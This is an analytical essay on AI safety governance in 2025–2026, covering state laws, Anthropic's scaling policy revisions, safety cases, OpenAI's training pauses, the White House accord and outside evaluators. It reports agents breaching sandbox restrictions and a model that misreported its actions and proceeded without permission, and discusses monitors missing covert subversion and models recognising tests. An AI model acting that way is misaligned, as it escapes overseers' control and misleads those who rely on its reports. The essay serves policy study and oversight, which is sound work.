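Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, there are no figures for how many developers comply with it. California's first official summary of incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Illinois's first audits will start in 2028. The summaries will combine incidents from all companies without naming the companies, so readers won't be able to check a particular developer's record. A summary that lists no incidents could mean that none happened, that nobody reported them, or that they fell below the high threshold for reporting.

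Requirements for published plans and incident reports survived bargaining in all three state laws, audits in only one, and the ban on risky releases in none. But New York and Illinois copied much of their text from California, so the three laws aren't independent tests of what legislators will accept.

Later data will have a similar limitation, because the same few developers are subject to all three state laws and the European one and will probably publish one safety plan for all four. If they become more careful in 2028, researchers will find it hard to tell whether the cause was Illinois's audits, the threat of European fines or the companies' own fear of an accident. Audit reports could at least show how often companies break their own plans, which no government has yet measured.

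## AI evaluation thresholds and safety cases: can the requirements be met?

The American state laws and the European code largely let AI companies write their own safety plans. How much these plans protect people depends on what the companies promise and whether they can keep those promises. Anthropic's plan has the fullest public record. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in 2026, partly because it doubted it could meet the later requirements alone.

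### A promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs.

Anthropic placed its 2023 models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and keep running without help. Anthropic would then need security that criminals were unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at significant expense. It also promised not to release such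 a model until thorough expert testing found no risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's policy was to pause training or delay release if its models improved faster than its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" and acknowledged that higher levels might need research breakthroughs. In effect, the company set itself a technology-forcing rule, with a pause or delay as the penalty for failing to meet it.

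### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to its model Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed them but could no longer rule that out, and under the policy that uncertainty was a reason to apply them.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate programs that read what users type and what the model writes. They block a narrow class of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours, which would give security staff time to notice.

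Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build these safeguards and says the cost to the company was reasonable. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. This is the company's own account, and it might have built some of the safeguards anyway. Still, the company made a demanding promise before it invested heavily in meeting it, which is the order we would expect if the policy prompted the investment.

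Anthropic was also loosening the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records three changes that bear on ASL-3:

- In October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough below a threshold. It also allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to develop better tests.
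- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building a model at the level below.
- On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

Anthropic justified the last change by arguing that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing the classifiers than from one employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement days before it applied, so it can't expect outsiders to accept the argument on trust.

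The March change drew criticism at the launch. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that the current version of the policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. That version didn't include the detailed warning tests that the original promise had covered.

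### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons.

Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, however, since making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

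Anthropic could follow the policy despite the ambiguity by applying safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, as it had in 2025. But the ambiguity made it hard to persuade others. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give governments and rivals clear evidence that they should act too, and an uncertain result is a weak argument for that.

Anthropic also thought it might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which ranks security for model weights from SL1 to SL5. The top level is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, and RAND called it "currently not possible". This supports Anthropic's decision less than it seems to, because the company had left its own higher levels largely undefined and was withdrawing from a requirement it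 only expected to write. The industry-wide recommendations in version 3.0 call for security at roughly SL4, even for the most dangerous abilities on the list.

The remaining reason was political. Governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth, so Anthropic could not count on a law that would bind its rivals. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

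The company decided against defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, which would have kept its promise on paper but, in its view, violated the spirit of the policy. This avoided something close to the mock compliance found in bank regulation, but left the company with an openly weaker commitment.

### One list for the company and another for the industry

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic intends to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

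| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helping expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
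| Sabotaging important work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that the model won't do this |
| Automating or greatly accelerating the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security research, and publish reports for outside review | Protect against state-backed users and the company's own executives, and show that the model has no dangerous goals |

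Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage, so the gap is in the other two rows. Its own plan also relies partly on a published roadmap of goals, which it calls public targets and not "hard commitments". It promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower goals just because it has missed them.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. It promises no delay when several competitors are close and one of them is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation.

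Some treaties are similarly conditional, taking effect only after enough countries ratify them. Anyone can count ratifications, but Anthropic has to judge its rivals' safeguards from whatever they choose to reveal. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April 2026, with the same main sections.

### Whether it gave way when it began to bind

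Critics argue that Anthropic took credit for a binding promise while it was easy to keep, then abandoned it when keeping it was about to become hard. The company's own documents support much of this. In 2023 it refused to excuse its models' risks by pointing to other companies' models, because that reasoning could start a race to the bottom. Version 3.0 permits the comparison, calling it "marginal risk analysis". If the comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an outside trust that helps oversee the company must approve.

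Anthropic can accurately reply that its promise to pause never took effect, because it met ASL-3 without having to pause and changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. But such a promise protects people only when a pause is due, so withdrawing it beforehand removes the same protection as breaking it. Withdrawing it openly does at least warn governments not to rely on it.

The argument that rivals would continue during a pause is stronger. If five developers each caused a fifth of the risk, a perfect pause by one would remove at most 20% of it, and less if its customers moved to the other four. But each developer can make the same argument, and if all five act on it, none will pause. The participation models predict the same problem for treaties and suggest addressing it with a rule that binds every large developer.

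Anthropic still chose to slow down after dropping the promise, though no one outside the company could have required it to. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, the company decided to delay the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### How a safety case works

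Earlier versions of the policy listed specific safeguards for each level. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and recommends that developers instead argue that each system is safe. This is in effect a safety case, which consists of a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into parts, and evidence for each part. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

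Suppose a developer claims that its staff can use a new model without it covertly working against them. The argument below has four parts. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluation group Apollo Research has agreed to examine these parts at OpenAI. The evidence and weaknesses are illustrative.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
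| Training didn't reward subversion | A review of the training tasks and how the developer graded them | Reviewers missed some tasks |
| Demanding tests don't bring it out | 1,000 tempting scenarios with no attempts | The model recognised the tests |
| The model hasn't tried it in real use | Records of its work inside the company | Monitors overlooked attempts |
| Its written reasoning would reveal an attempt | Experiments in which monitors look for planted examples | Real attempts look different |

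A model that makes no attempts in 1,000 test scenarios could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If staff gave it a million comparable tasks a year, it could make up to 3,000 attempts. A monitor that caught 99% of them would miss 30. The developer would then have to show that 30 undetected attempts a year could do little harm, perhaps because no single task gives the model access to anything vital.

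The four parts also depend on one another. Clean records from real use are good evidence only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt, so an error in the fourth part also undermines the third. If the model behaves well in tests because it can tell them from real work, the 0.3% figure doesn't apply to real work. A critic can see these connections in a well-written safety case, but a checklist would show only four passes.

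### The Nimrod

Organisations can also use an expensive safety case to avoid looking for problems. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence the year before.

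The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. The company QinetiQ, an independent adviser, failed to catch the problems. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases" so that people would not begin by assuming safety.

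The disaster shows where safety cases can go wrong, but one disaster doesn't show that they work worse than fixed rules, and British industries have continued to use them. Staff at an AI company may also infer that a new model is safe because earlier ones caused no catastrophe, although a new model can differ from its predecessor far more than one flight differs from the next. They may also be writing the safety case while colleagues wait to release the product.

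David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before quitting, made a related complaint in October 2026. He blamed a culture of sprinting from launch to launch and thought new rules alone wouldn't fix it, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup against human error.

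### OpenAI's version

OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Under them, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, monitor models live, and keep tamper-proof records of what the models do. The guidelines do not cover the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described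 a wider process, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the September guidelines a good list to aim for but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of risks can miss those nobody thought of. Thezvi also wanted developers to count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. The guidelines leave approval to senior managers, and thezvi would add the board and technical staff. Haddon-Cave's findings make the need for these additional approvers more pressing, because the people who wanted the Nimrod's safety case finished also judged it.

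### Have OpenAI's requirements stopped anything?

A requirement binds if it makes a company do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers three examples.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A month earlier, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

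OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered. This is the best evidence that the framework constrains OpenAI, because the company applied the stricter rule on preliminary evidence and bore the resulting costs and delays. But the break-in would have forced some response even without a framework.

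OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. As in August, the company acted after an accident, whereas a safety case is supposed to reveal such gaps beforehand.

The last example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled at the end of September. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Internal tests found these problems before release, which is how the process should work.

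OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI planned to use the same underlying model for later versions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Even a company with no safety policy might have held back a product that misled its customers. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and that failed only a test for some rare catastrophic behaviour.

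### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a two-page accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of protection: controls on what their models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor to check them too, and an independent board committee to oversee it all.

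The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes it as an attempt to answer public concern without new government rules. The accord still marked a change for an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators because of their supposed ideology.

On 3 December the six companies agreed on a schedule, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline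 for finishing.

The order of the deadlines matters too, because companies will hire auditors a month before the standards for their controls are due. Each company's minimum standards are also internal, so an auditor could find that a company fully met them without helping the public compare it with a rival.

### A common standard

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it wrote one set of tests for everyone, auditors could check each company against the same standard. Three companies can probably agree more easily than six, but a body limited to those three would leave out Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now runs Musk's AI business), all of which accepted the December deadlines.

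Competition law is a further complication, because rivals who agree to delay products can look like a cartel. American carmakers were once sued for jointly keeping clean technology off the market. A government order would remove much of that legal risk. OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory rules based on capability while working on voluntary standards with other companies.

OpenAI's latest proposal shows how hard it may be to write a standard that outsiders can check. The company wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. InfoCom reports that the limits would be based on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step, so a lower figure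 means a better model.

A model's perplexity depends on how a company calculates it. Models read text in fragments, and an English word contains about 1.3 fragments on average. A model with a perplexity of 4 per fragment therefore has a perplexity of about 6 per word (4 to the power of 1.3). If the limit were 5, the model would be below it by the first method and above it by the second. A standards body could specify the method and the test text, but it would still have to deal with reasoning techniques that make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges both problems.

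### Outsiders with desks

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November.

| Company and assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
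| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
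| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and another company were seeking significant control over what reviewers published, so the evaluators seem to have bargained for more independence.

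On 12 September, Altman had also promised employee-level access. Thezvi argues that the November agreements fall well short of that promise because they are brief, exclude the company's internal messages and restrict whom assessors can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI presents them as a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

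Both companies choose their own assessors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, and neither has adopted the random assignment and independent rechecking that made audits there more honest. METR's reputation may do more to keep it honest than a small Indian audit firm's did, because METR would lose much of its value to everyone if it missed something obvious.

### What an outsider could verify today

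| Promise or proposed duty | Who could check it now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan or risk report on time | Anyone | A punctual report can still be a poor one |
| Hire an auditor by 31 December | Anyone, if the company names the auditor | The audit has no deadline |
| Block help with biological weapons | Skilled testers, by trying to get round the block | They can find holes but can't show that none remain |
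| Protect a model from theft | Security experts with inside access | Publishing the details would help thieves |
| Apply safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold | Evaluators with access to unreleased models | The tests may not settle whether it has |
| Pause training when safeguards fall behind | Assessors with access to internal records | Everyone else has to rely on announcements |
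| Stay within a perplexity limit | Nobody outside the company | The figures come from the company's private code |
| Delay a model if all serious rivals have strong safeguards | Nobody | The evidence is spread among competitors |

The duties that anyone can check mostly concern documents and appointments. Checking the duties that would do most to prevent a catastrophe requires inside access, and so far the access companies give doesn't match the promises they make. METR probably has enough access at Anthropic to tell whether the company has paused training, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause when its own safeguards fall behind. OpenAI holds models back until they pass a safety review, but according to thezvi, none of its four assessments will check whether it follows its own safety commitments.

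Adding that question to the next round of agreements would require no new science. OpenAI's guidelines already recommend keeping records of its agents' actions that nobody can edit afterwards. If it kept similar records of training runs and safety reviews, an assessor could use the dates to check whether each review came first. Judging the quality of the reviews would take longer, and for the rarest and worst risks the assessor might reach no firmer answer than Anthropic did about biology.
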